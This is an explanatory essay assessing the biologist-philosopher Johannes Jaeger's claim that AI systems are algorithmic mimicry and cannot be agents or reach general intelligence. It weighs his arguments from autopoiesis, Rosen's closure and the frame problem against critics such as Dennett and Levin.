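# Johannes Jaeger's argument that AI is algorithmic mimicry and not agency

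## What does Johannes Jaeger claim about AI, and how strongly?

Johannes Jaeger (also spelled Jäger) is a biologist and philosopher in Vienna who holds that only living organisms are agents, because only they act on their own behalf and for their own goals. In his view, computer programs can imitate what agents do, sometimes very well, without becoming agents themselves. He therefore argues that present methods will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of general intelligence instead of skill at one task such as chess or translation. His reasons come from biology, and he finds it surprising that such arguments are absent from the debate about AI.

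Jaeger trained as a laboratory geneticist working on fruit flies, then turned to mathematical models of the flies' gene networks. He headed a laboratory at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona from 2008 to 2015, according to the FEBS Network's profile *Johannes Jaeger*. He then directed the Konrad Lorenz Institute, a center for research on evolution and cognition near Vienna, according to his profile at the Complexity Science Hub. His research project at the University of Vienna ran from December 2022 to August 2025, according to the university's page *Johannes Jäger, MSc PhD*. He now works freelance. The podcast Brain Inspired introduces him as a freelance researcher and associate faculty at the Complexity Science Hub, and his speaker biography for a December 2025 talk, C3VOC's *Johannes Jäger*, also describes him as freelance. He told the podcaster Matthew Sheffield, in *How you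 think about minds influences how you view the world*, that he had probably always been more of a philosopher, and that his current work is still biology, done with philosophical methods.

Jaeger developed his argument about AI over several works. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argued that nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have, and that algorithms therefore cannot discover new uses as organisms do. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, widened this into a general comparison of organisms and algorithms. It appeared as a preprint in June 2023 and as a commentary in the journal *Neurons, Behavior, Data Analysis, and Theory* in February 2024. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), including the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, argued in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can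 fully capture how a living thing picks out what matters to it. Since then Jaeger has written "The Cyborg Myth", which argues against the idea that people could gradually replace themselves with machine parts. He has also given talks on the ideology he sees behind the AI industry and has been posting chapters of a book in progress, *Beyond the Age of Machines*.

### The thesis and its vocabulary

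Jaeger bases his argument on three differences between organisms and AI programs. First, organisms manufacture themselves (autopoiesis) and so have a goal that nobody gave them, to go on living, while people set a program's targets. Second, organisms have no division between software and hardware, because a cell's coded instructions help build the machinery that reads them. Computer engineers keep the two as far apart as they can. Third, organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined, while a program stays in a "small world" of well-defined ones.

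The scope of this claim depends on what counts as an algorithm, and Jaeger defines the term broadly. He means any sequence of precisely defined logical or mathematical operations that reliably performs a computation. The operations may run in parallel or be chosen partly by chance, and the sequence need not end. His standard is the universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 and that can run any program. Ordinary digital computers approximate it.

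A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, fits this definition. It is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts those weights, using an enormous body of text, until the network predicts well how a text continues. An LLM still belongs in Jaeger's category even though no programmer writes its rules of grammar or its facts by hand, and even though it usually picks its words with some randomness. Anyone who disagrees with him about LLMs therefore has to dispute his view of what algorithms can do.

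He also calls "artificial intelligence" a misnomer because, he writes, the field is not concerned with intelligence, and he proposes "algorithmic mimicry" instead. He would accept "IA", for intelligence augmentation, where the mimicry is useful to people. He would drop the term "AI agent" because he considers "algorithm" sufficient, and because AI research and biology use "agent" differently. Roli and colleagues note that an agent in AI research is an algorithm that turns inputs from sensors into outputs through effectors, while in their account of biology, agency is a system's ability to start actions from within its own boundaries. To illustrate the difference, Jaeger cites the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, which defines a software agent as a program that acts continuously and autonomously on behalf of a person or an organization. He emphasizes "on behalf of" because it puts the source of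 the goals outside the program.

Jaeger's warning about the double meaning of "agent" is fair, and keeping the two senses apart prevents a good deal of confusion. But calling a system's output mimicry, as he proposes, assumes that the real thing is missing, which is what his argument is supposed to establish. He told Sheffield that the term is "not something that's going to catch on." In 2023 he had placed himself firmly at the "stochastic parrots" end of the debate, using a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors applied to programs that stitch words together without reference to meaning. In the conversation with Sheffield, he said that the phrase is not a very good one and that he prefers to speak of a very complex tool that a human user can use to make sense of things.

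### What Jaeger means by general intelligence

For his definition Jaeger goes to Herbert Roitblat's 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*. General intelligence, on this account, includes at least seven abilities:

- reasoning, above all drawing inferences
- solving problems
- learning
- using common-sense knowledge
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- coping with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
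- finding new ways to represent what one knows

Jaeger claims that only reasoning, problem solving and learning can be properly formalized, and learning only as far as what is learned can be put into explicit statements. By formalizing he means stating the ability as exact rules over symbols, with nothing left to context. He says AI research deals exclusively with these three abilities and cannot deal with the other four.

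Common sense is one example of the abilities Jaeger has in mind. Roli and colleagues describe it as a way of reacting to everyday problems that people share at a given place and time, so its content varies between societies. A general definition probably does not exist. They find no clear answer to whether a computer with common sense should behave as the people around it would or develop a common sense of its own, suited to computers. In 2022 they said only that a complete formalization of such abilities "remains elusive", but a year later Jaeger wrote that algorithms cannot deal with them.

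That step is open to doubt even if nobody will ever write down a definition of common sense. Image classifiers learn to pick out cats from examples, though nobody has written down a definition of a cat that a computer could use. In the LessWrong thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a puzzled reader raised much the same point about the 2022 paper, suggesting that a system that learns should not need the list of uses in advance. Jaeger's reply in the mimicry paper is that any patterns a network finds were already in its data, however hard they were for people to see, so the network never gets beyond the formal world its makers gave it. That may be true of the patterns, but it does not yet show that a system with enough of them must fail at the tasks for which people use common sense.

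### From "extremely unlikely" to "never"

Jaeger states his conclusion at different strengths, often within one paper, and they are not interchangeable.

In some statements, Jaeger forecasts that AGI or artificial agency is very unlikely, but he doesn't rule it out. In the abstract of the mimicry paper, he calls it "extremely unlikely" that true AGI can come out of the current algorithmic framework. In the introduction, he puts the probability that an LLM will ever achieve something like an organism's agency at "almost infinitesimally small". He adds that genuine artificial agency would take conceptual breakthroughs in the design of algorithms, along with radically new materials and computer architectures, and that none of these are on the horizon.

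In the same paragraph, Jaeger also makes a different kind of claim, that no purely algorithmic system is capable of true embodied agency, even inside a robot. Later he adds that an LLM cannot set its own goals and "never will", and that algorithms will always remain tools for real agents. Roli and colleagues had already written in 2022 that AGI "cannot be fully attained" in any system equivalent to a universal Turing machine, with or without a robot body. In 2024, Jaeger and colleagues extended this claim from AGI to agency, cognition and consciousness in general, none of which they regard as computational at its core. They write that only organisms are true agents.

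Neither the forecasts nor the prohibitions cover everything that people might build. Jaeger predicts that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. He repeated this to Sheffield, and said in so many words that he does not think it impossible to create a real agent. (He also expects it to be a disaster.)

The mimicry paper is inconsistent about whether algorithms could achieve AGI. It calls AGI "extremely unlikely" within the current algorithmic framework, but other sentences in the paper rule it out there. The paper also lists breakthroughs in the design of algorithms among the requirements for artificial agency, and it is hard to see why if no algorithm can be an agent. These claims would fit together if Jaeger held that agency is impossible for algorithms, and possible in principle but a long way off for anything else. Jaeger comes close to this position in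 the interview, insisting that LLMs will never be able to think as long as the field stays with software running on the present kind of hardware.

The shift between calling AI agency extremely unlikely and calling it impossible matters because the same evidence can affect the two claims differently. Suppose a program appears that seems to choose its own aims and handle situations its makers never foresaw. Someone who had called this extremely unlikely would have to reconsider, while someone who had called it impossible for any algorithm could conclude that the mimicry had improved. Most of Jaeger's reasoning concerns what algorithms are and hardly ever how well they perform on tests, so if it supports anything, it supports the impossibility claim. It seems best to treat that as his position and "extremely unlikely" as cautious phrasing.

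### Does the definition settle the matter in advance?

One of the seven abilities on the list is setting one's own goals, and Jaeger says that whether an algorithm can acquire AGI depends crucially on it. An obvious objection is that if general intelligence requires self-set goals, and only living things can have them, then every computer is ruled out before anyone tests one.

The 2018 philosophy paper *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* criticizes a related view, that mind and life are the same. Read strongly, that view rules out artificial cognitive systems simply because they lack the right biological setup, which many cognitive scientists may find far too restrictive. The paper points to an alternative in which agency comes in grades, from the minimal agency of bacteria to the flexible perception and action of humans. Roboticists could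 then try to create agency directly at the level of perception and action, bypassing the biology. Jaeger does not equate mind with life, and he credits bacteria with agency but not cognition. His view still has the same result for computers, because he and his colleagues see a sharp break between the living and the non-living, which a machine can't bypass by starting at a higher grade of agency.

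Jaeger answers the complaint that his definition is rigged by saying that it follows what people ordinarily mean. He writes that researchers in the field treat intelligence as problem solving, often as the optimization of some score, and that this is far too narrow for the "everyday meaning" of general intelligence. He has a point, since most people would think something was missing in a person who solved every puzzle put in front of them but never formed an aim or noticed that they were working on the wrong puzzle. He also didn't invent the list himself. But he offers no evidence about everyday usage beyond his own sense of it, and specialists have no agreed definition to set against his. Yufik, Kozma and Kroger (2026), in *Neurobiological foundations of cognition and progress toward artificial general intelligence*, still put "what is intelligence" first among the open problems of their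 field.

The main rival definition of AGI is based on performance. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Microsoft researchers who reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023 reasoned similarly, from the model's success on new and difficult tasks in many areas. Whether a system passes such a test doesn't depend on where its goals come from. The word "autonomous" need not conflict with Jaeger's view either, since he grants that algorithms can have some autonomy, in the sense of selecting among tasks without direct human intervention. A program could therefore be AGI by OpenAI's standard but not by his, even if both sides agreed on every fact about what it does. Roli and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities" may still be possible.

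Part of the dispute is about a word, but Jaeger also makes predictions about performance. He writes that algorithms may beat people at well-defined tasks, including long mathematical proofs, but cannot compete at tasks that require situated common sense, a change of frame, or making sense of ambiguous and misleading information. People can test these predictions by observing what AI systems do, regardless of what they call the systems.

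The requirement about goals is harder to check, and the appeal to everyday meaning supports it less than it seems to. Ordinary speakers may well expect an intelligent being to have its own goals, but they probably don't also expect those goals to arise from a body that continually manufactures itself. Jaeger needs this further premise because without it a machine might acquire its own goals in some other way. The premise isn't in the list of seven abilities, so it has to come from his theory of biology.

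## Why does Jaeger think only living things can have goals of their own?

Jaeger bases his account of goals on how a single cell maintains itself. He takes the details from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who in 2021 described a free-living cell as three processes that depend on one another. Metabolism makes the cell's large molecules, such as proteins and the fatty molecules of its membranes. A new protein is a chain that can't function until it folds into its proper shape, which it does only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Pumps and channels in the outer membrane maintain that composition by letting nutrients in and waste out. The pumps are themselves folded proteins, and so are the enzymes that metabolism needs. If any of the three processes stops, the other two soon stop too.

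Jaeger generalizes from this with the idea of a constraint, meaning anything that narrows what a physical process can do, as a pipe does for water. A candle flame keeps going by using up energy, and so does a hurricane. An organism also uses energy, but it spends some of it on building constraints, and those constraints channel further energy into building more. When each constraint in the system comes from other constraints and helps to produce others in turn, the system has organizational closure. (It is closed only in this respect. Matter and energy have to keep flowing through it.)

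A cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart, so Jaeger treats staying alive as every organism's first goal. He thinks agency also requires an organism to act in ways that suit its surroundings. A bacterium swimming toward higher concentrations of a nutrient, for example, needs something that works as a prediction of where the food is. A simple evolved mechanism can provide this without thinking. In Jaeger's account, a system has natural agency if it maintains itself and acts in ways that suit its surroundings, and if its actions start from its own organization.

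The fact that a cell would fall apart if it stopped working does not by itself show that it has a goal. A flame also goes out if it stops drawing in wax and air, but we don't say that it has a goal. Jaeger can answer that a cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, while a flame makes neither the candle nor the wick. Jaeger and colleagues add that closure gives an organism a minimal standard of right and wrong, because the right thing for it to do is whatever keeps it alive. There is a clear physical difference here between cells and flames, but Jaeger's critics dispute whether it gives cells goals in the sense that matters for intelligence.

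### Software that builds its own reader

The second difference, which Jaeger calls embodiment, is that a cell has no division between software and hardware. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run any program, and running a program doesn't change the chip. DNA resembles software in that each group of three DNA letters stands for one of the building blocks of proteins. People often compare DNA to the tape of a Turing machine, and the enzymes that read it to the machine's reading head. Jaeger objects that the tape helps make the head, since DNA encodes those enzymes. The code also isn't enough by itself, because the genome doesn't encode how proteins fold. Folding depends on physics and on a fluid that only a whole working cell can maintain.

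Jaeger thinks putting a program in a robot does not close this gap. A camera turns light into numbers for the program and a motor turns the program's numbers into movement, but engineers supplied both devices and the rules for these conversions. A bacterium, by contrast, makes its own sensors and means of swimming through the same processes that keep it alive.

Jaeger writes that to overcome the limitation, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware, according to its own goals and specifications. The new materials and computer architectures he wants are meant to make this possible. The closest examples he can find are chips modeled on nerve cells and chips whose circuits software can rewire within preset limits. This makes a self-building machine a remote prospect but doesn't rule it out, and the gap looks more like an engineering problem than his "never" suggests.

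### Why he thinks scale won't help

Jaeger distinguishes computational complexity from organizational complexity in reply to some people who expect agency to appear in large enough networks, as other abilities that nobody programmed have. He calls a process computationally complex if the only way to learn what it will do is to run every step. (Computer scientists more often use the term for the time or memory that a problem requires.) Such a program can surprise its makers, but its instructions and the computer it runs on stay fixed. Organizational complexity is the kind found in cells, where the parts produce and limit one another, and new rules for the whole system can emerge as it runs.

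More data and more parameters add only to computational complexity. Jaeger calls the architecture of LLMs "too flat" for the circular organization of a cell and concludes that agency is not a matter of scale. If agency requires organizational closure, this is a good argument that size alone can't produce it, since a network with ten times as many weights is no closer to making its own chips. It is a weaker argument against programs in general, because some programs rewrite their own rules, as Jaeger acknowledges when he discusses simulations of life.

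Jaeger thinks that when AI systems seem to pursue aims of their own, those aims come from people. Designers decide what training rewards, somebody selects and formats the data, and a user writes the prompt. He told Sheffield that so many steps separate the people who assemble the data from the people who use the program that users overlook the human contribution, and the result seems lifelike. He particularly likes the example of OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. Each agent has a "soul file", in which a person writes its personality. The agent then acts by itself, and people marvel at behavior that Jaeger thinks somebody designed.

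The soul file shows where that agent's character began. But a child doesn't choose the temperament she is born with either, and she still grows up to have goals of her own.

### Evolution, training and the origin of goals

Natural selection gave organisms their starting goals by preserving variants whose behavior led to more offspring. Training similarly gives a network its dispositions by preserving adjustments that improve its score. If a program's goals are somebody else's because training shaped them, it is not obvious why the goals of a bacterium or a person, which evolution shaped, are their own.

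The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this objection in his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality". He imagines a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can only get there by hibernating in a capsule. To protect the capsule for four hundred years, the person builds a robot around it. The builder can't foresee what the robot will meet, so the robot has to be able to find energy, avoid danger, deal with other robots and revise its plans. However cleverly it behaves, all its purposes derive from its builder's. Dennett then points out, borrowing from the biologist Richard Dawkins, that people are survival machines for their genes. If the robot's purposes are merely derived, so are ours. Dennett was writing mainly about where meaning comes from, but the argument also applies to goals.

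Jaeger and colleagues reject Dennett's "intentional stance" because it only encourages people to treat living things *as if* they had agency. Their own theory also suggests a reply about the robot. They hold that an organism's goals are its own because the organism is fragile and mortal. True motivation can come only from this precariousness, although designers can impose something that resembles motivation. On this view, evolution may explain how a bacterium came to swim toward sugar, but the sugar matters to the bacterium now because it would die without it, whereas a chatbot faces no comparable risk if it answers badly.

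This argument is better than the one about soul files, and it makes a different claim. It treats a goal as the system's own if the system's existence depends on pursuing it, regardless of who or what produced the goal. Dennett's robot is then a difficult case, because it too will stop for good if it fails to find energy. Jaeger could reply that the robot only protects parts that somebody else made, while a cell makes its own. His argument would then rest entirely on self-manufacture, and he would still need to explain why making one's parts creates a goal when protecting them does not.

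Organisms that sacrifice themselves also pose a problem for Jaeger's argument. He explains most such cases by inclusive fitness, the idea that selection favors behavior that helps relatives who carry the same genes. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder fits this explanation well, but her goal then comes from the history of selection on her genes and conflicts with her own survival. Jaeger treats such cases as exceptions, while Dennett would treat them as evidence that ordinary goals come from selection too.

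Jaeger also emphasizes that a program does not have to work to persist. Users can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance. Between prompts, ChatGPT exists only as a pattern on a disk, while the cells of someone in a coma are still keeping themselves alive. Storage alone can't be the decisive difference, though, because laboratories revive freeze-dried bacteria and clinics thaw human embryos whose metabolism had all but stopped during years in liquid nitrogen. Unlike a program, a thawed embryo resumes manufacturing itself.

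A person can tell an AI agent to maintain, improve and perpetuate its own code. AutoGPT, a 2023 program that had a language model plan and carry out steps toward a goal, could already roughly interpret such an instruction, though it wasn't competent enough to carry it out. By Jaeger's reasoning, even a program that succeeded would not be maintaining itself as a living thing does, for two reasons. First, the instruction came from a person. A Big Think columnist sympathetic to this line of thought similarly says that any machine that could fix itself would be following our plan. Second, maintaining code is not manufacturing a body, since the program would still run on chips made by somebody else.

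Only the second answer holds up. If AGI came out of a biological laboratory, as Jaeger predicts, its makers would have planned much of the organism. If that organism could still be an agent, then human planning doesn't disqualify a system from being one. The remaining requirement is that a system physically produce itself, and no current AI system comes close to meeting it. An automated factory would come much closer if it made its own chips, robots and power supply and was controlled by software running on those chips.

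### Levin's case against a sharp line

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks it is a mistake to look for a boundary between organisms and machines. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin (2025) complains that people who insist on the boundary seldom say whether they mean the dull machines of the twentieth century, today's artifacts or anything engineers could ever build. He adds that these people can't solve the problems raised by beings, such as cyborgs, that are partly natural and partly engineered. For Levin, every system can be described to some extent as a mechanism and to some extent as an agent, and experiments have to show how far each description works. For example, treating the body as a machine works well for a surgeon but not for a psychoanalyst.

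Jaeger replies, in his conversation with Sheffield, that Levin's framework leads to absurd results. By his account, Levin first held that sorting algorithms, the simple programs that put lists in order, think and have experience, and later that minds belong to a Platonic realm that acts on the brain as patterns. Jaeger says someone who reaches such conclusions should recheck his assumptions, and he dismisses this kind of work as "cargo cult philosophy", which looks like philosophy but lacks the essentials. He blames the assumption that everything is computation. That diagnosis is doubtful, even if Levin's conclusions are absurd, because Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, calls traditional computationalist views of life and mind insufficient. He proposes instead that non-physical patterns, some of them kinds of minds, shape both organisms and machines.

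Levin's complaint about definitions also only partly applies to Jaeger, who defines a machine as a system that corresponds to a Turing machine and serves a purpose imposed from outside. Cyborgs are a harder problem for him. A person with a pacemaker depends on a part that her body did not make and cannot repair, yet nobody doubts that she is an agent. If closure can be incomplete in her case, Jaeger has to say how incomplete it can become before agency is lost, so the line he draws is less sharp than he makes it sound.

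### Would a simulated organism be an agent?

Suppose somebody simulated an entire cell on a computer, including its metabolism, internal fluid and membrane. Jaeger sees no reason why algorithms could not imitate autopoiesis, using methods that current AI systems don't use. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann showed long ago that a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change according to fixed rules, can contain a pattern that reproduces itself. Other programs let operations redefine the program's own rules.

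Jaeger denies that a simulated cell would be alive. You can simulate a waterfall, he told Sheffield, but you won't get wet standing under it. A simulated pocket calculator, however, really does add, so the argument depends on whether agency is more like wetness or addition. If agency consists in physically making oneself, it is like wetness, because the simulated cell makes no molecules and the computer keeps running whether the cell lives or dies. If agency consists in a certain pattern of choosing and acting, it is more like addition. The waterfall illustrates Jaeger's position well but gives no reason to prefer the first account of agency to the second.

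Jaeger also argues, in a 2023 blog post excerpted by the P2P Foundation in *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities*, that any simulation of an organism must leave something out. He accepts the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a universal Turing machine can carry out any calculation people can perform by following rules. But he rejects the physicist David Deutsch's much stronger claim, made in 1985, that such a machine could exactly simulate every physical process. He sees no evidence for it, and argues that the equations of classical physics and general relativity involve numbers that no program can compute and that quantum mechanics adds indeterminacy. Jaeger and colleagues also call it a category mistake to treat the world as computation, because Turing was describing what a person does when calculating by rote.

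Jaeger may well be right about Deutsch's conjecture, but this helps his argument less than he thinks. Uncomputable numbers are as much a problem for simulating a stone as a bacterium, so they don't distinguish living things from nonliving ones. And one can expect artificial agents without believing that the universe is a computer. One only has to think that a good approximation would preserve whatever makes something an agent, and Jaeger accepts that useful approximations are possible. He needs an argument that applies specifically to organisms, and he turns to Robert Rosen for one.

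Rosen, a mathematical biologist, argued in his 1991 book *Life Itself* that no algorithm can completely capture a living system. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out his model of an organism as three equations:

f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f, B(f) = Φ

Here A is the material and energy that a cell takes in, and f is the machinery, such as enzymes, that turns them into the network of reactions B. The repair process Φ makes f out of B. Something must also make Φ, and if that were another repair process, it would need a maker too, and so on without end. Rosen avoided this regress by having B make Φ, so that every producer in the system is also a product of it. He called this "closure to efficient causation", and it is closely related to organizational closure.

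Rosen's proof used a variant in which f, rather than B, makes Φ, so f has two jobs. He assumed that in a machine each job has its own part. Treating the organism as a machine therefore means splitting f in two. Φ then has two things to make and must split as well, which leaves part of Φ with nothing to maintain it. Adding another part repeats the problem, so the loop never closes. Rosen concluded that organisms are not machines and that no computer can fully simulate them.

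In 2006, the computer scientists Chu and Ho attacked the assumption about separate parts in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*. They imagined two copies of a cellular automaton side by side, one running a simple machine and the other blank, and then swapped their roles. A square that helps perform a function in the first arrangement does nothing in the second, so what a part does depends on the state of the whole, even in an ordinary computer. If machines don't meet Rosen's requirement either, an organism's failure to meet it doesn't show that the organism isn't a machine. Chu and Ho concluded only that Rosen had failed to rule out life in a computer, not that such life is possible.

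Rosen's former student Aloysius Louie declared Chu and Ho's argument "null and void". According to their paper *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007), he objected that they had offered a counterexample to a proven theorem, defined mechanisms wrongly and misdrawn Rosen's diagram. They replied that a correct counterexample would show the proof to be wrong, but that they had only examined one of Rosen's own examples of a machine. They added that their reasoning did not use the disputed part of the definition and that their diagram matched one in Rosen's book. Chu and Ho have the stronger case on these points, as they report them.

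Mossio and colleagues solved the equations directly. Substituting the first and third into the second gives a definition of f in terms of A and f itself. Circular definitions like this are common in programming, where they are called recursion. Mossio and colleagues wrote the equations in lambda calculus, a formal system as powerful as a Turing machine in which one expression can serve as function, input or output. A standard operator then yields an f that satisfies them. In programming terms, f outputs B, B outputs Φ, and Φ outputs f. They solved Rosen's variant in the same way. The solution is only an existence proof, with no realistic biology in it, but it shows that this kind of closure is computable.

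Jaeger cites this work when he grants that computers can imitate closure, but in the blog post he calls Louie's later derivation of Rosen's result mathematically "airtight" and says the claim has survived many attempts to refute it. That is too strong. Mossio and colleagues suggest that Rosen's proof might be correct if it covers only computations that eventually halt, but a program for a self-maintaining loop need not halt, and Jaeger's own definition of an algorithm includes programs that never do. Korbak (2023) also points out, in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, that Rosen's argument assumes one can model living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material. Jaeger's account of embodiment suggests the opposite.

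One version of Rosen's claim survives. Rosen distinguished simulating a system from modeling it in a strict sense, which requires the model to have the same causal structure as the system. Mossio and colleagues agree that no computer can model life in the strict sense, because no computer produces its own reading head by running. But this is the point Jaeger already made about DNA and enzymes, and it doesn't depend on a theorem. They also suspect that a full model of life may turn out to be uncomputable for other reasons, such as the turbulent physics inside a cell, but acknowledge that nobody has a formal argument for this.

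## Can an algorithm work out what matters in an open-ended situation?

Jaeger's third difference between organisms and programs is the kind of problem they face, and it leads him to testable predictions. He takes the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage, who used them in 1954. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of steps that might connect them. Jaeger's example in Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) is chess. The number of possible games is astronomical, but the rules determine which moves are legal in any position. A small world can therefore be enormous, and some of its problems may be too hard for any computer to solve.

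In a large world, most problems don't come clearly defined. Someone who comes home to a wet kitchen floor has to decide whether to think about the pipes, the weather or the dog, with no rules for which facts matter. Information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. People have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it, a process Jaeger and his co-authors call relevance realization.

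AI researchers ran into a version of this difficulty early on. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which was originally about how to program a robot that reasons in logic. Its programmers need a way to specify what an action leaves unchanged without writing out every unaffected fact. Philosophers widened this into the question of how a reasoner knows which facts to consider at all. In 1984 Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls both out together. The designers make the next robot consider the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it blows up too, while it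 is still going through thousands of irrelevant ones in order to ignore them.

### The regress, and how a bacterium escapes it

Jaeger argues that no improvement to the search procedure will solve these robots' problem. A search needs limits, and setting them requires first identifying which aspects of the situation are relevant. Identifying those takes another search, which needs its own limits, and so on without end. He concludes that the problem of relevance generally has no algorithmic solution.

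Yet even a bacterium copes with an open-ended situation, by swimming toward sugar and away from toxins. Jaeger told Sheffield that it does this "very mechanistically", because it evolved to. Its receptors respond to some chemicals and not to others, and bacteria with less useful receptors left fewer descendants. This mechanism is already in place when the sugar arrives, so the bacterium doesn't search for what is relevant and the regress never starts.

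A trained network can avoid the regress in the same way. In an LLM, a calculation called attention determines how strongly each word in a text affects the processing of others. Attention takes a fixed number of steps, using weights that training has already set. No programmer wrote a rule that bombs matter more than wall colors, but a current chatbot that reads about the wagon will point out the bomb immediately. It will do as well with a new story in which the wagon carries a leaking can of paint. The regress shows that a system can't discover what is relevant by search alone, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm that starts, as a bacterium does, with dispositions left by earlier trial and error.

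One of Jaeger's two replies is that nothing matters to the network itself, because it isn't alive. This repeats his argument about the origin of goals and doesn't address whether an algorithm can work out what matters. A system might pick out what matters for somebody else's purpose without caring about anything.

His other reply is that bacteria sometimes break their own rules. Humans descend from something like a bacterium, so at some point such a creature must have done something nobody could have specified beforehand. Roli and colleagues contrast this with Avida, a simulation in which small programs compete and reproduce. Its digital creatures have evolved into parasites and predators, but they can exploit a "new" food source only if the programmers made it edible when they set up the simulation. Roli and colleagues argue that every simulation of this kind eventually stops becoming more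 complex.

This difference between evolution on computers and evolution in nature is real, and it is some of Jaeger's best evidence. But it concerns what whole populations do over very long periods. A program could produce far less novelty than the biosphere and still handle any situation that a person could.

Jaeger told Brain Inspired that there has been "absolutely zero progress" on the frame problem since the 1950s. This is wrong about the original puzzle in logic. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whose encyclopedia article on the frame problem Jaeger cites, considers that version more or less solved. The wider problem remains open in philosophy, because nobody has a general theory of relevance. But it is a much smaller practical obstacle than it was, since chatbots now routinely do something that Dennett's robots failed at.

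### Can a program find new uses for an engine block?

In 2022, Roli and colleagues approached the question through affordances, the possibilities for action that a thing offers to a particular agent. One of their examples is an engine block. It is meant to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. The argument goes roughly as follows:

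1. The uses of an object depend on the goals, abilities and circumstances of whoever uses it. These keep changing, so nobody can list all the uses in advance.
2. One use doesn't follow logically from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that it opens coconuts.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and rules, which Roli and colleagues call its ontology.
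4. An algorithm therefore can't discover a use that its ontology doesn't already contain or imply.
5. Organisms do discover such uses, so they can do something that no algorithm can.

The first two steps are plausible. The problem is the inference from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". A program can produce things without storing a list of them. A few rules of grammar generate more sentences than anyone could write down, and a short program can keep finding prime numbers for as long as it runs. Roli and colleagues partly concede this. They say that a planning program could find the coconut trick if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is about using an engine block on a coconut. A program with enough general knowledge of this kind would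 find many uses that nobody had given it.

Roli and colleagues may mean something stronger, that no program could ever generate *all* the uses. Their examples don't establish this either. Every use that somebody can describe in English is a string of letters, and a very simple program could print every possible string, starting with the shortest. It would eventually print "crack a coconut on the corner of an engine block". The program would be useless, because it would also print endless nonsense and couldn't pick out the good suggestions. So the difficulty lies in choosing among possibilities, which is the problem of relevance again. A machine also wouldn't have to find every use to match people, since people don't find every use either.

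Roli and colleagues give another example in which choosing looks hard. A robot has to open coconuts, and its only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. By moving around at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But how would it know that this will be useful, and that the block's ability to move left will not? Several such discoveries have to come together before a coconut opens, and until then the robot has no sign of progress. This is a fair description of the problem with learning by trial and error from nothing, but a robot controlled by a model trained on a great deal of human writing can start with the idea of hitting the coconut against something hard.

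Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that machines learn. They reply, as Jaeger does a year later, that training never takes a system beyond the formal world its designers set up. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which people can combine in endless ways, but only as the studs allow. If somebody has sticky tape and a knife, the studs no longer determine how they can join two bricks.

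The formalism does stay fixed, but this restricts a system less than the Lego example suggests. The twenty-six letters of English don't limit what people can write about. An LLM works with a fixed vocabulary of word fragments, and it can still suggest the tape and the knife. One could reply that tape and knives were already implicit in its training data, but the person at the table had also come across tape before. Roli and colleagues need a way to tell a new use from one that was "implicitly" there all along, without deciding by whether a human or a machine discovered it.

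Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so nothing it does comes from "the historicity of internal organization". One online reader of the paper took "historicity" to be an obscure word for memory, and objected that LLMs have plenty of it, in their gigabytes of trained weights and in the long text they can process at once. The objection succeeds against the sentence as written, since two models with different training will answer the same question differently. Roli and colleagues would probably answer that they mean more than memory, because an organism's past states physically build its present ones. This is the self-manufacture argument again, and it is hard to see why a system would have to build its own body to notice that an engine block has sharp corners.

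### Goals, actions and affordances that change together

In a 2024 paper on relevance, Jaeger and colleagues argue that what is relevant depends on both the organism and its surroundings. A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but the single-celled paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. Water flows easily around the porpoise, so a streamlined body is an advantage. No feature of the world is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal evolutionarily fit in every environment.

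On this account, organisms keep track of what is relevant by setting competing strategies against each other and switching between them when necessary. Their goals, their possible actions and the affordances around them also shape one another. Suppose a hiker wants to reach a hut and finds a river in the way. She can use a fallen tree as a bridge if she can balance on it. Halfway across, she notices trout and wants to fish. Her goal led her to the tree, the tree made it possible to cross, and crossing gave her a new goal.

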